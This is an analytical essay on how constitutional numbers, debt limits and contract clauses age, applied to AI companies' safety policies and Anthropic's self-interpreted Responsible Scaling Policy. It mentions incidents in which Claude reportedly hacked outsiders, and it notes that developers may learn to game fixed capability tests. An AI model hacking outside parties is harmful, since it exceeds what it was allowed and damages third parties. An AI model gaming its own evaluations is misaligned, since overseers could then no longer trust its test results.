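But the study has only 49 observations from one four-year period, and its instruments are weak. By a common rule of thumb, instruments predict the troublesome variable well enough if their F statistic is about 10 or more, and the F statistic for the three variables Brown uses only as instruments is 2.4. He reaches the same substantive conclusions with a method better suited to weak instruments, but the direction of the effects still deserves more confidence than their size. Judges may also hold back in states where the legislature can easily retaliate with an amendment, which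 would explain the effect of amendments but not that of length.

A detailed text therefore still needs a judge, who has less freedom to choose what a clause means but more occasions to rule that officials have broken it. This is presumably what distrustful voters want. The estimates also suggest that detail works better with regular amendment. In Brown's model, about one amendment a year is enough to greatly reduce invalidations in the median state. The worst combination is a detailed text that nobody updates, because the court must keep enforcing outdated instructions.

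### A company that interprets and amends its own policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) assigns "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application" to its Responsible Scaling Officer. The same officer proposes changes to the policy, approves decisions to develop or deploy models, oversees the policy's implementation and receives reports of violations. A constitution would normally divide these jobs among several branches of government.

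Anthropic has added some protection against abuse. Staff can report a violation to at least one executive who doesn't answer to the officer, and a report about the officer's own conduct also goes to a member of the board. About once a year, an outside party checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. This review expressly covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". These arrangements could expose misconduct, but they give nobody outside the company authority over what the policy means.

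This weakens any principle in the policy. The wording of the promise in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) to keep risks "below acceptable levels" could have lasted for decades. But Anthropic decided which levels were acceptable, much as if Congress had decided in 1918 whether factory work counted as commerce. The current version calls for Anthropic to explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks, and in most cases the chief executive and the officer make the "ultimate determination" of whether the risk assessment is adequate. Outsiders can criticise the published explanation, but they can't overrule it.

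In July 2026 Anthropic settled a question about the meaning of its threshold for automated research and revised the wording. One way for its models to reach the threshold is for AI to cause a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. Discussion of the threshold had raised the case where overall progress is steady or slowing but would be dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic decided that a model would not cross the threshold in that case. It reasoned that if help from AI merely offsets a slowdown from other causes, the existing trend may well continue instead of speeding up.

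The argument is reasonable, and Anthropic was open about it. The company explained the change in its log, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on the updated threshold near the beginning. But the answer also makes the threshold harder to reach, and Anthropic, the company it binds, made the decision. In court, someone with an interest in the stricter reading would have argued for it before a judge with no stake in the outcome. Without such a process, outsiders have to judge the reasoning themselves, and they know less about the models than Anthropic does.

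More detailed rules wouldn't solve the problem, because no independent body amends them either. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that one of its security standards had to withstand, and it put its protections under that standard into effect the same month. It again gave a reason, saying that the misuse it feared was more likely to come from users who got past a model's filters than from an employee who stole the model. The change may have been sensible, but in Versteeg and Zackin's design the voters correct the instructions, and here the company corrected its own. Even Delaware, which holds no referendum on constitutional amendments, requires two-thirds votes in two successive legislatures, with an election in between.

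The same difficulty arises with goals that look easy to check. Anthropic's safety roadmap included a plan to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to bypass its safeguards. The method was supposed to match or beat the combined efforts of everyone in the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find jailbreaks. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company reached the goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, and then removed it from the roadmap. The goal concerned chemical and biological weapons, while the bounties used for the comparison tested the company's biological weapons classifiers. Anthropic itself decided that this was enough, though the question of interpretation was small. GovAI notes more broadly that the roadmap and the risk reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

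### Motivated reasoning and empty compliance

People who want firm commitments from AI companies worry that vague policies leave room for motivated reasoning, in which someone settles on a convenient conclusion and then finds arguments for it. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin gave an example in his complaint about a letter Anthropic sent to Congress, which Zvi Mowshowitz summarises in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic wrote that incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" rather than as evidence of misaligned goals, and later walked the letter back. An officer who decides whether a model's risks are acceptable has to interpret similar evidence and has the same reasons to prefer the milder reading.

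Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of the RSP, accepts that the worry is fair but thinks its proponents overlook the drawbacks of rigid commitments. AI changes fast, and a firm promise can commit a company to a measure that turns out to do little for safety. When the staff who carry out a requirement find it unreasonable, they may focus on meeting its literal terms and neglect its purpose. For example, if a policy requires a fixed number of hours of testing, a team that thinks the tests are pointless can complete the hours and learn nothing. Karnofsky also fears that burdensome requirements with modest benefits will turn people against safety work in general.

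Karnofsky's own experience complicates both positions. Under the earlier policy, a finding that a model had crossed one of the highest thresholds would in practice have required Anthropic to pause or slow its work. He says this created enormous pressure to conclude that models had not crossed the line, although he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. A strict rule can therefore invite motivated reasoning too, because someone must still decide whether the condition that triggers it has been met, and the temptation to say no grows with the consequences of saying yes. Karnofsky is defending a change he promoted, but he is also frankly describing pressure inside his own company.

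Karnofsky makes a good case against rigid wording, but it doesn't justify leaving the interpretation to the company. An independent judge could hold the company to the purpose of a rule when it has satisfied only the letter, and could reject an overly generous reading of a principle. Without such a judge, the choice between a rule and a principle mostly determines where the company exercises its discretion.

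Discretion can work in favour of safety. Anthropic made clear in April 2026 that it remains free to pause development even when its policy doesn't require it. Late in the year it postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay. But the same discretion also lets a company proceed without delay. In the announcement of the delay, Amodei also called for a law that would let regulators block the training or release of models whose risks they judged unacceptable. "Unacceptable" is as vague as the wording of the old RSP, but under such a law Anthropic would no longer decide what it means.

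## How fixed numbers and test methods age inside constitutions

Judges can give "commerce" a new meaning, but they have almost no room to reinterpret "twenty dollars." When a number in a constitution becomes outdated, it sometimes becomes irrelevant. If it still constrains officials, they can evade, suspend or amend it.

### The twenty-dollar jury trial

The US Constitution of 1787 guaranteed juries in criminal trials but not in civil ones. According to the National Constitution Center's *Interpretation & Debate*, James Madison drafted what became the Seventh Amendment amid fears that the omission would lead to a second constitutional convention. The amendment, ratified in 1791, preserves the right to a jury in "Suits at common law, where the value in controversy shall exceed twenty dollars". Suits at common law are roughly the kinds of claim that English juries used to hear. The twenty-dollar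 minimum presumably kept petty disputes from taking up jurors' time.

Academy 4SC's *Seventh Amendment*, a page for students, estimates that twenty dollars when the amendment was adopted would be over $500 now. Nobody has adjusted the twenty-dollar threshold, so on paper a person suing over a restaurant bill can have a constitutional right to a jury.

Hardly any suit for just over twenty dollars reaches a court where the Seventh Amendment applies. The Supreme Court has never applied the amendment to state courts, which hear nearly all small claims. For federal suits between citizens of different states, Congress sets its own minimum, which it has raised five times, from $500 to $75,000. President Washington signed the first minimum into law the day before Congress passed the amendment, so the twenty-dollar figure has never had any effect in these suits. Claims under federal law have generally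 had no minimum since 1980, but filing one costs about $400, and few people would pay that to recover $21.

Academy 4SC writes that the Seventh Amendment's twenty-dollar threshold has "functionally been ignored", though nobody had to disobey it. The general words around it still matter. In 2024, the Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, can't have its own judges impose civil penalties for fraud, because the accused has a right to a jury. The argument was about what counts as a suit at common law, and the twenty dollars played no part.

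### A flash test for lamp oil

When Oklahoma became a state in 1907, many households still lit their homes with kerosene. Gasoline was cheap, and sellers who mixed it into lamp oil made a product that could explode. Inspectors checked for gasoline with a flash test, slowly warming a sample and passing a small flame over it until the vapour ignited. The temperature at which the vapour ignites is the flash point, and oil with a higher flash point is safer. Inspectors also measured the oil's density with a floating instrument marked in degrees on the Baumé scale.

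Oklahoma's constitution sets the flash test for lamp kerosene at 115 degrees Fahrenheit and the density test at 40 degrees Baumé, "Until changed by the Legislature" (Oklahoma Senate, *Oklahoma Constitution Article XX*, 2022). The clause refers to the laws of Oklahoma Territory, which ceased to exist at statehood, for the flash test method.

The legislature used its power in 1990. The definition it adopted, reproduced in Justia's *"Kerosene" defined* (2023), requires a flash point of at least 100 degrees and a density of at least 40 degrees on the American Petroleum Institute scale, which the oil industry had switched to in the 1920s. The two scales happen to nearly agree at 40 degrees, so the change of unit made little difference here.

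It's hard to be sure that Oklahoma weakened the safety standard by 15 degrees, as it appears to have done, because flash test results depend on the equipment. An open cup lets vapour escape and usually gives a higher reading than a closed one. Neither the constitutional clause nor the 1990 definition specifies the cup, so a reader can't tell from the two numbers how much protection changed. A threshold tied to a test has a definite meaning only as long as people run the test the same way.

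The clause caused no legal trouble because its drafters let the legislature change the number instead of entrenching it. Its main fault today is that the constitution still prints 115 degrees, which hasn't been the legal minimum for decades. Letting the legislature change the figure was reasonable because the limit restrained people who sold oil. A limit on the legislature itself would have been worthless if the legislature could change it.

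### Debt limits in dollars

State debt limits restrain legislatures. American states borrowed heavily in the 1830s to build canals and railways, and nine of them had defaulted by 1842, after a financial panic. Before 1840, no state constitution limited the legislature's borrowing. Ratchford's *Constitutional Provisions Governing State Borrowing* records that most states added restrictions because of their experiences in the nineteenth century.

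Some states limited their debt to a fixed sum. Ohio's constitution of 1851 allows the state to owe up to $750,000 to cover revenue shortfalls. Ohio then had about two million people, so the limit was roughly 38 cents per person. With nearly twelve million people now, it is about six cents, even before adjusting for inflation. Inflation makes a fixed debt limit stricter every year, whereas it reduced the value of the twenty-dollar minimum until that minimum excluded almost nothing.

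Ohio's voters have responded with a long series of amendments, each authorising borrowing for a particular purpose. States have also found ways to borrow without an amendment, because the limits apply only to guaranteed debt, which a state promises to repay out of its taxes. For example, a legislature that wants a toll bridge can create a separate bridge authority, which sells revenue bonds and repays the investors from tolls. If the tolls fall short, the investors have no claim on the state's taxes, so courts have accepted that the state itself owes nothing. *Limits on Borrowing and Donations in the Louisiana Constitution of 1975* concludes that most states can now borrow any amount for nearly any purpose.

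Economists who have tried to measure what states actually do, not just what the law permits, disagree about how much states evade debt limits. Von Hagen (1991), in *A Note on the Empirical Effectiveness of Formal Fiscal Restraints*, found that restraints affect states' fiscal choices but do not prevent extreme outcomes, and that they lead states to replace restricted debt with unrestricted debt. *The Political Economy of State Government Debt*, a California Institute of Technology thesis, also finds some circumvention, but very little compared with the effect of the limits. Kiewiet and Szakaly (1996), in *Constitutional Limitations on Borrowing*, doubt that states generally issue non-guaranteed debt to get around the rules. Poterba (1996) reads the research as showing that strict rules against deficits reduce them, especially when combined with borrowing limits.

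A borrowing limit therefore seems to reduce the kind of debt it covers, but some of that debt reappears in forms the limit doesn't cover. Kiewiet and Szakaly find less guaranteed debt in states that prohibit it or require a referendum than in states that require a legislative supermajority or tie the limit to revenue. The thesis also lists referendums and dollar limits among the more effective restrictions. It suggests that flexible limits look ineffective partly because many are too loose to restrict anything.

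A limit set as a percentage can become too loose. Hawaii's constitution limits each county's debt to 15% of the value of its real property. Land prices then boomed, and by 1996 the counties could legally have owed $17 billion. A column in The Garden Island, a local newspaper, called that figure far out of line with reality.

### Germany's debt brake

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, limits the federal government's structural deficit to 0.35% of gross domestic product (GDP) a year. Parliament adopted this "debt brake" in 2009, after the financial crisis, and it applied in full to the federal government from 2016. Unlike Ohio's limit, the German limit rises in euros as prices and output grow. *Public finances* (2026), a report by Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, puts the limit at €15.2 billion in 2026 and €17.2 billion in 2030.

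The word "structural" affects the result as much as the number does. The government may borrow more in a slump and must borrow less in a boom, and the Basic Law leaves the details of this adjustment to ordinary statute. In the federal plan for 2026, the government intends to borrow €40.4 billion subject to the brake. It subtracts €15.6 billion for the weak economy and €9.6 billion for financial transactions, such as loans it expects to get back. That leaves €15.2 billion, which is exactly the limit.

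The adjustment for the economy relies on an estimate of what the country would produce at normal capacity, which nobody can observe directly. In October 2026 the government concluded that the economy would return to normal in 2031 instead of 2030. Hansen (2026) reports in *Herbstprojektion gibt Klingbeil mehr Spielraum für neue Schulden* that the new forecast permits €6.8 billion more borrowing from 2028 to 2030. It also reduces the allowance for 2027 by €2.5 billion, so the revision doesn't look like manipulation. But it shows that the government can change what an entrenched number permits by revising a forecast.

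#### What the brake achieved

Germany's public debt fell from about 80% of GDP in 2010 to just under 60% in 2019, and the federal government took on no net new debt from 2014 to 2019. This left Germany plenty of room to borrow when the pandemic came. Low interest rates and high employment explain part of the improvement, but Germany's debt brake probably helped too. Kirchgässner and Feld (2006), in *On the Effectiveness of Debt Brakes*, found that fiscal constraints significantly reduced deficits in Switzerland's 26 cantons between 1980 and 1998. Even in 2025, Germany's debt was 63.5% of GDP, compared with 88.7% for the euro area.

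The newspaper taz, in *Kommission zur Schuldenbremse*, credits the debt brake with Germany's comparatively low debt but says it left the state without the investment needed to maintain things like the railways. The brake never prohibited investment. Governments share the blame because they could have paid for it by raising taxes or cutting other spending, but did neither on the scale required.

The number was also stricter than its purpose demanded. If a government borrows a fraction *d* of GDP every year, and GDP grows at rate *g* before adjusting for inflation, its debt eventually settles at

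debt as a share of GDP = *d* × (1 + *g*) / *g*

If GDP grows 3% a year, borrowing 0.35% of GDP a year takes the debt towards 12% of GDP. Yet the debt brake's aim is to bring the debt down to 60%, according to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Reform der Schuldenbremse*. Schnitzer (2026), who chairs the council of economists that advises the government, also judges the pre-2025 rule more restrictive than necessary in *Lektionen für die Reform der Schuldenbremse*.

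#### Suspension and the 2023 ruling

A majority of the members of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, can suspend the borrowing limit in a natural disaster or another emergency beyond the state's control. They did so for 2020, 2021 and 2022. At first the exception worked as the drafters intended, because without it a government that couldn't borrow in a pandemic would have had strong reason to attack the rule itself.

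In early 2022 a new government had parliament move €60 billion of unused permission to borrow for the pandemic into a climate fund, for use in later years. Opposition members sued, and in November 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court declared the transfer void. It held that the government hadn't adequately explained how the climate spending would help overcome the pandemic emergency, and that emergency borrowing couldn't be saved up for future years. With 2023 almost over, the Bundestag suspended the brake for that year too.

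The court could enforce the limit because the rule was precise, the opposition had the right to sue, and the judges didn't answer to the government. A vaguer requirement on the same subject has been a much weaker restraint. The Basic Law requires the government to repay emergency debt "within an appropriate period of time". Repayments were due to start in 2023, but parliament postponed the start to 2028, and the government now plans to begin in 2033, as the Bundesbank reports. The debt totals €324.7 billion.

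#### The amendment of March 2025

The governing coalition broke up in November 2024 after a long quarrel over the budget. The Christian Democrats and Social Democrats, who were preparing to govern after the election of February 2025, wanted to spend much more on defence and infrastructure. In the new Bundestag, parties that opposed their plan would hold more than a third of the seats, enough to block an amendment. So in March they amended the Basic Law in the old Bundestag, which was still in office, with the votes of the Greens.

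*Reform der Schuldenbremse* (Dullien, 2026) lists the changes to Germany's debt brake. The federal government may borrow without limit for defence spending above 1% of GDP. A special fund may borrow €500 billion over twelve years for infrastructure and climate protection. The federal states, which previously had no allowance for structural borrowing, may now borrow a combined 0.35% of GDP.

The federal government's own limit is still 0.35% of GDP, and the plan for 2026 meets it exactly. But once the special funds and the defence exemption are included, the structural deficit in that plan is 3.6% of GDP, about ten times as much. Some of the borrowing meant for infrastructure also pays for other things. The Bundesbank compares €46 billion of borrowing for federal infrastructure in 2027 with an increase in investment of only €17 billion over 2024. This resembles the substitution that von Hagen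 found in American states, except that Germany's constitution itself now provides the unrestricted category of borrowing.

Germany's Stability Council, which monitors public finances, expects debt to reach 78.25% of GDP in 2030, according to *Expertengremium rechnet mit stark steigender Verschuldung in Deutschland* (Krämer, 2026). In November 2026 parliament's budget committee approved a 2027 budget with €210.4 billion of new borrowing, the second-highest amount since the Second World War, according to *Germany set for near-record new borrowing in 2027 after difficult budget deal* (2026).

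A commission of fifteen politicians and experts considered replacing the fixed percentage with a formula that would set a new ceiling each year from the level of debt, economic growth and a target for reducing debt, as reported in *Expertenkommission erwägt atmende Schuldenbremse*. The members couldn't agree how high the ceiling should be and made three separate proposals. The Christian Democrats' side would keep 0.35% for as long as total debt exceeds 60% of GDP. The Social Democrats' side would allow 1.5% for the federal government and the states together, more than half of it for investment. Under the formula above, that would take debt towards about 50% of GDP. Two economists wanted to rely more on the European Union's rules and on full employment as a yardstick.

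Any of these would need a two-thirds majority. dpa-AFX's *Hürden für Schuldenbremse-Reform extrem hoch* reports that Chancellor Friedrich Merz called the obstacles to another amendment "extremely high". The exemptions are now as hard to remove as the limit was to loosen. The brake is still in force, but in late November Gabriel Felbermayr, another of the government's economic advisers, urged the coalition to work towards "reactivating" it, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Ökonom Felbermayr* (2026).

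### Which numbers last

Some constitutional numbers have caused few problems. American presidents have served four-year terms since 1789, and each state still has two senators. Anyone can count years and senators, and new technology doesn't change how to count them. These numbers also don't have to be correct in the way a safety limit does, since a five-year term might work about as well if everyone knew when the next election was. But 0.35% of GDP and 115 degrees are estimates of how much is safe, and they can be wrong from the start or become wrong later.

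A fixed number can become outdated even if its unit stays the same. The US Constitution allows at most one member of the House of Representatives for every 30,000 people. The average is now about one for every 760,000, so population growth has made that limit as irrelevant as the twenty dollars. Technology can also make a date outdated. New presidents used to take office on 4 March, four months after the election, which made sense when people travelled by horse. In 1933, the Twentieth Amendment moved the date to January.

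Terms of office are also less permanent than the US presidency suggests. Several of the original American states elected a governor every year, and nearly all states have since moved to four-year terms. The federal numbers must have lasted partly because the federal Constitution is hard to amend. Presidential term limits in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia were changed despite their clear units, because the presidents they restrained had the means to change them.

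A countable number does make a breach obvious. If a president with a four-year term stays for a fifth year, nobody can plausibly dispute the count, and rivals who want the job have a reason to object. A government that exceeds a structural deficit limit can dispute the estimate of the output gap, and a kerosene seller can dispute the cup used to test the fuel. A numerical capability threshold for AI would be open to similar disputes, because it would be an estimate of danger that depends on a test.

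## Choosing how specific a lasting rule should be

A drafter who expects a number to become outdated can write a principle instead, but then has to trust whoever interprets it. Lawyers and economists have tried to work out when this trade-off is worthwhile, starting with the burdens each kind of wording creates.

### The cost of writing and the cost of applying

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules from principles, which he calls standards, by when someone decides what they require. Lawmakers who ban driving faster than 55 miles an hour decide in advance how fast is too fast. If they instead ban driving at an excessive speed, that decision is largely left to a court, which makes it later when judging a particular driver.

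A legislature can set a speed limit or simply ban excessive speed. If it sets a limit, it works out what speed is safe once. If it only bans excessive speed, drivers have to guess what is safe and courts have to investigate each case. A rule therefore usually takes more work to write, and a principle takes more work to apply, so rules make sense where many similar cases will come up. Suppose a rule takes 1,000 hours to write and one hour per case to apply, while a principle takes 100 hours to write and ten hours per case to apply. The rule saves time overall after the first 100 cases.

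Drivers can also find out what a speed limit requires by looking at a sign. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to act on a rule because they can learn its content more easily. He treats the amount of detail as separate from the choice between a rule and a principle. A principle can come with a page of factors for the court to consider, and a rule can be a single number, like the minimum age of 35 for American presidents.

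A developer judges only a limited number of new models against its capability thresholds each year, so if only the frequency of use mattered, a general principle would be enough for the thresholds. The filters that screen a model's conversations are applied to millions of cases, so it is worth defining in advance exactly what they must block.

Timing complicates the comparison with driving. A court rules on the driver after the journey, but a developer has to apply its safety principles before it releases a model, because a later ruling could come too late to prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic's officers do this when they rule on a Risk Report. It takes a lot of expert work for each model.

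Rules also go out of date, a problem that Ehrlich and Posner (1974) brought into the economics of law in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*. The more facts a rule depends on, the more ways it can become wrong. Oklahoma's kerosene clause depended on a temperature, a density scale and the test equipment. Fon and Parisi, in *Codifications and the Optimal Specificity of Legal Rules*, model how specific a law should be, with a high volume of litigation favoring specificity and a fast-changing subject favoring generality.

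Principles still age to some extent, because courts fill them in with precedents that later courts and citizens rely on much as they would on rules. Landes and Posner, in *Legal Precedent*, treat these precedents as a stock of capital that loses value as unforeseen conditions arise. Courts replace it by deciding new cases. The wording "excessive speed" can stay the same for a century, but a 1920 ruling on what speed is excessive would be little help in judging a driver today.

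### Rigidity and discretion

Battigalli and Maggi's *Rigidity, Discretion, and the Costs of Writing Contracts* (2002) describes two ways a contract can fall short. A contract is rigid if people's obligations don't adjust enough to circumstances. It leaves discretion if it doesn't specify their behaviour in enough detail. Ohio's $750,000 debt limit is rigid, and Germany's vague deadline for repaying emergency debt leaves discretion. Both faults can be worth accepting, because describing circumstances and behaviour takes time and money.

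*Contracting over Time when Writing is Costly* (Battigalli and Maggi, 2000) gives the example of an airport that wants a guard to search a passenger's bag if and only if the bag is red. The airport can write a conditional clause (search red bags only), which means describing both the action and the circumstance. It can halve the writing cost with a rigid clause (search every bag). Or it can write nothing and leave the decision to the guard, who in this model always prefers to do the opposite of what the airport wants.

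The best choice depends on how uncertain the airport is about the bags and how much a correct decision matters. The invented figures below assume a penalty of 2 for each item described, and a value of 10 for a correct decision on an important task and 3 on a minor one.

| Clause | Important task, 90% of bags red | Important task, 60% red | Minor task, 90% red | Minor task, 60% red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
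| Search red bags only | 6 | 6 | −1 | −1 |
| Search every bag | 7 | 4 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| No instruction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When nearly all bags are red, the rigid clause is best for both tasks because it's easy to write and rarely wrong. When the colour is harder to predict, the airport should add the condition if the task is important and leave it to the guard's judgment if it isn't. *Trade Agreements as Endogenously Incomplete Contracts* (Horn, Maggi and Staiger, 2006) takes a similar approach to trade and also finds that rigidity is relatively more attractive when uncertainty is small.

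Discretion is worth nothing in the table only because the guard's interests are completely opposed to the airport's. An AI company's managers also have reasons to avoid a disaster, so their discretion should be worth something. How much it is worth depends on how far their interests diverge from the public's.

#### Amending a contract as events unfold

Battigalli and Maggi (2008), in *Costly contracting in a long-term relationship*, find that an uncertain world favours conditional clauses over simple ones that are amended often. In their model, the parties can rewrite a clause in every period after seeing what has happened. If things rarely change, a simple clause with an occasional amendment is cheapest. If things change constantly, the parties would have to describe the required behaviour over and over, so it's cheaper to write a conditional clause once. In between, they may start with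 a simple clause and later replace it with a conditional one. Battigalli and Maggi point to supply contracts in the US natural gas industry, many of which gained conditions over the years.

This result assumes that the parties know which facts will matter, and AI developers mostly don't. The parties in the model don't know whether the next bag will be red, but they know that colour is what matters, and they and the courts agree on what "red" means. The people who wrote the first safety frameworks could make a commitment conditional only on dangers they could already describe. A conditional clause doesn't help when an AI system has an ability that nobody has thought of, or when a test turns out to measure the wrong thing.

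Battigalli and Maggi also consider promises that no court enforces, which people keep only because breaking them would damage a valuable relationship. Voluntary safety frameworks are roughly this kind of promise. In the model, informal promises are enough for tasks the agent only slightly dislikes, but the tasks the agent dislikes most need enforceable clauses because the temptation to shirk them is greatest. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, which was probably the promise in its policy that was hardest to keep.

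#### What trade negotiators settled for

Making an agreement longer can't remove the need to choose between rigidity and discretion. The members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) negotiated for about eight years to produce an agreement of some 24,000 pages. Horn and colleagues still call it extremely incomplete, and note that governments lacked a concise definition of "subsidy" after more than fifty years of trying to limit subsidies.

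Tariff negotiators combined a fixed limit with flexibility. Each government promises a maximum tariff for a product and may charge less. The maximum doesn't change with circumstances, but it does little harm in years when a low tariff suits everyone. This works because the other countries worry only about tariffs that are too high. Anthropic's promise to keep its filters at least as robust as an earlier version has the same form, but it sets a minimum instead of a maximum, since the public has no reason to complain if the filters are stronger.

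Horn and colleagues also show why the right amount of discretion can change. When a country imports more, it gains more by manipulating its domestic taxes and subsidies at its partners' expense, so its partners have more reason to restrict those policies. This may be why the WTO introduced rules on domestic subsidies that the earlier trade agreement lacked. By the same reasoning, a company's discretion over safety becomes more dangerous as delaying a release costs the company more money.

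The analysis even supports some escape clauses. When a surge in imports tempts a government to protect its producers indirectly, letting it raise its tariff for a while may do less damage than a rigid ceiling, because it then has less reason to use indirect means. American states that used revenue bonds to get around their debt limits had no such escape clause and could have relaxed the limits only by constitutional amendment.

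### How long a rule stays out of date

A simple calculation brings entrenchment into the comparison. It's an illustration devised for this purpose and not a published result. Suppose that a rule which fits its subject stops fitting at a yearly rate *h*, and that once it has stopped fitting, somebody repairs it at a yearly rate *a*. On average, the rule then fits for 1/*h* years and stays out of date for 1/*a* years, and so on in turn. In the long run,

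share of time out of date = (1/*a*) / (1/*h* + 1/*a*) = *h* / (*h* + *a*)

Entrenchment lowers *a* because it makes repairs slower. It does not affect *h*, which depends on how fast the subject changes. The table gives three cases. The value of 0.9 for a fast-changing subject is roughly what the speed at which AI test methods become outdated suggests.

| Case | *h* | *a* | Average time the rule fits | Average time to repair it | Share of time out of date |
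|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow subject, slow repair | 0.05 | 0.5 | 20 years | 2 years | 9% |
| Fast subject, slow repair | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13 months | 2 years | 64% |
| Fast subject, fast repair | 0.9 | 12 | 13 months | 1 month | 7% |

The first two rows have the same amendment procedure, which takes two years. That delay is tolerable for a rule that stays sound for twenty years, but a rule that stays sound for only thirteen months would be out of date most of the time. Stronger entrenchment makes this worse. If amendments took ten years, the twenty-year rule would be out of date a third of the time and the thirteen-month rule 90% of the time.

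To choose between a rule and a principle, a drafter has to compare these shares with the harm from discretion. Say that an outdated rule does 100 units of harm a year. The yearly losses are then 9, 64 and 7. If a principle loses 30 a year because the people who interpret it favour themselves, the rule is better in the first and third cases and much worse in the second. The rule breaks even with the principle when

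*a* = *h* × (harm from an outdated rule − loss from discretion) / loss from discretion

With these figures, a rule on the slow subject is worth having if repairs take less than about eight and a half years on average. For a rule on the fast subject, the average has to be less than six months, and hardly any constitution could be repaired that quickly.

In the third case, the rule is repaired about 0.84 times a year. If each repair takes 20 units of expert time and argument, repairs also add nearly 17 units to the yearly loss, more than twice the harm from the rule being out of date. The rule's total loss is then 24 units a year, still lower than the principle's 30.

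Outdated rules also usually differ in how much harm they do. The twenty-dollar minimum for jury trials has been obsolete for generations and does almost no harm. An outdated test for whether an AI model could help someone build a biological weapon might do a great deal. Drafters could therefore tolerate some rules being out of date much of the time and others almost never.

#### Repairs that weaken, and people who adapt

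The model treats every change as a repair, but some changes weaken a rule that its subjects find inconvenient. If one revision in ten does this, a rule revised 0.84 times a year is weakened about every twelve years, while the rule in the second case, revised less than once every three years, is weakened about every 31 years. A fast revision procedure keeps a technical rule current but also gives its opponents more chances to weaken it. A company that can revise a rule within a month can do so even when the rule needs no repair. A drafter would like repairs to be quick and weakenings to be slow, but a single procedure can't provide both.

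People also respond to a rule, so *h* depends partly on what the rule requires. American legislatures created bridge authorities partly because debt limits gave them a reason to. A developer that has to stay below a fixed score on a fixed test will learn how the test works, and its models' scores may then mean less, even if nobody sets out to cheat. A principle is harder to game in this way, but the company knows better than any outsider what a precaution would cost, and it can exaggerate that cost when it argues about what is reasonable.

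Finally, the model assumes that rules become outdated at a steady rate and that people notice when they do. But AI progress can come in jumps, which may make several tests useless at once. An outdated test may also keep producing reassuring results, so the repair doesn't begin until somebody grows suspicious.

### An argument for rules that age

In *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010), the law professor Paul Ohm argues that it can be useful for a law to go out of date. Lawyers often advise legislators to avoid naming particular technologies, so that a law will still apply when people switch to new ones. Ohm objects that a surveillance law written this way gives the police powers over technologies that the legislators never considered. If the law names a technology, it will go out of date, and the legislature will have to reconsider the balance between policing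 and privacy.

In 2001, for example, Congress broadened a law on devices that record the telephone numbers a person dials so that it also covered addressing information on the internet. Because the old wording was specific, Congress had an occasion to consider whether the two kinds of information reveal the same amount about a person. The new wording is general enough to cover later kinds of communication without another debate.

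But lawmakers don't always revisit an outdated law. In 1986 Congress allowed investigators to obtain emails without a search warrant if the emails had been stored for more than 180 days. Few people then left messages on a provider's server that long, but cheap storage soon made it normal. In 2010 a federal appeals court held that the Constitution requires a warrant for the contents of emails. In 2016 the House voted 419 to 0 to change the law, but the Senate never voted on the bill.

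The difference probably depends on whom the outdated wording hurts. If a law gives the police too little power over a new technology, they have a reason to ask Congress to change it and enough influence to be heard. If it gives them too much, the people affected are scattered and may not know that investigators have read their email. In the model's terms, the repair rate *a* is higher when an outdated rule hurts someone who can get it changed.

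A drafter of safety commitments could use this by making tests expire. If an outdated test lets every model through, the developer loses nothing by leaving it alone. If the test instead expires after a year, and the developer must treat any new model as dangerous until a new test is in place, the developer will want to replace it promptly. It may also want a weak replacement, so somebody else would have to approve the new test. Ohm's argument also requires outside approval, since he wanted the police to have to ask the legislature rather than update their own powers.

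### Starting with principles and moving towards rules

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) applies these considerations to government regulation of advanced AI. It gives "AI systems should be safe and secure" as an example of a principle. Its example of a rule is a requirement to train models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training. A developer can tell at once whether it has complied with that rule, but the rule would hold every developer to one technique even if somebody found a safer one.

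They treat specificity as a matter of degree, to be decided separately for each requirement. A policymaker should ask how specific the requirement should be at most, and who should specify it. Asking who should specify it brings up an option that lawmakers can miss if they think only of choosing between rules and principles. A statute can state a principle and leave a regulator, an outside body or the developers to write the rules under it. Companies would then still have detailed instructions, but the legislature wouldn't have to write or update them.

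Schuett and colleagues applied these questions to the nine safety practices that the British government set out in guidance in 2023. Five of these are capability scaling (which covers policies like Anthropic's RSP), model evaluations, sharing information about models, securing model weights (the files that contain a trained model), and preventing misuse. The other four are channels for reporting vulnerabilities, identifiers for AI-generated material, research on AI's risks, and controls on training data.

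These practices become outdated at different rates. A rule that a developer must publish an address for vulnerability reports and answer them within a fixed number of days could last for many years, because it doesn't require an estimate of how dangerous a model is. A detailed protocol for testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack depends on what models and defenders can do at the time. In the model above, the reporting rule has a low *h* and the testing protocol has a high one, so a drafter who gave both the same level of detail would choose the wrong level for at least one of them.

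Schuett and colleagues generally advise governments to begin by requiring developers to follow high-level principles, with rules for the few matters that are ready for them. They recommend that regulators and third parties closely monitor how companies comply, and that governments urgently build up their own expertise. They think the requirements should probably become more rule-based over time. The gas contracts developed similarly, with the parties adding conditions as they went along.

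They say this advice assumes that AI's risks are poorly understood and change rapidly, and that many safety practices are still new. They also assume that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, but that their incentives don't match the public interest. Regulators are assumed to lack expertise and information, and to find it easier to judge whether a company's practices are adequate than to write detailed rules. The last assumption is that developers can cope with some uncertainty about what the law requires. They write that anyone who rejects these assumptions might prefer more rules.

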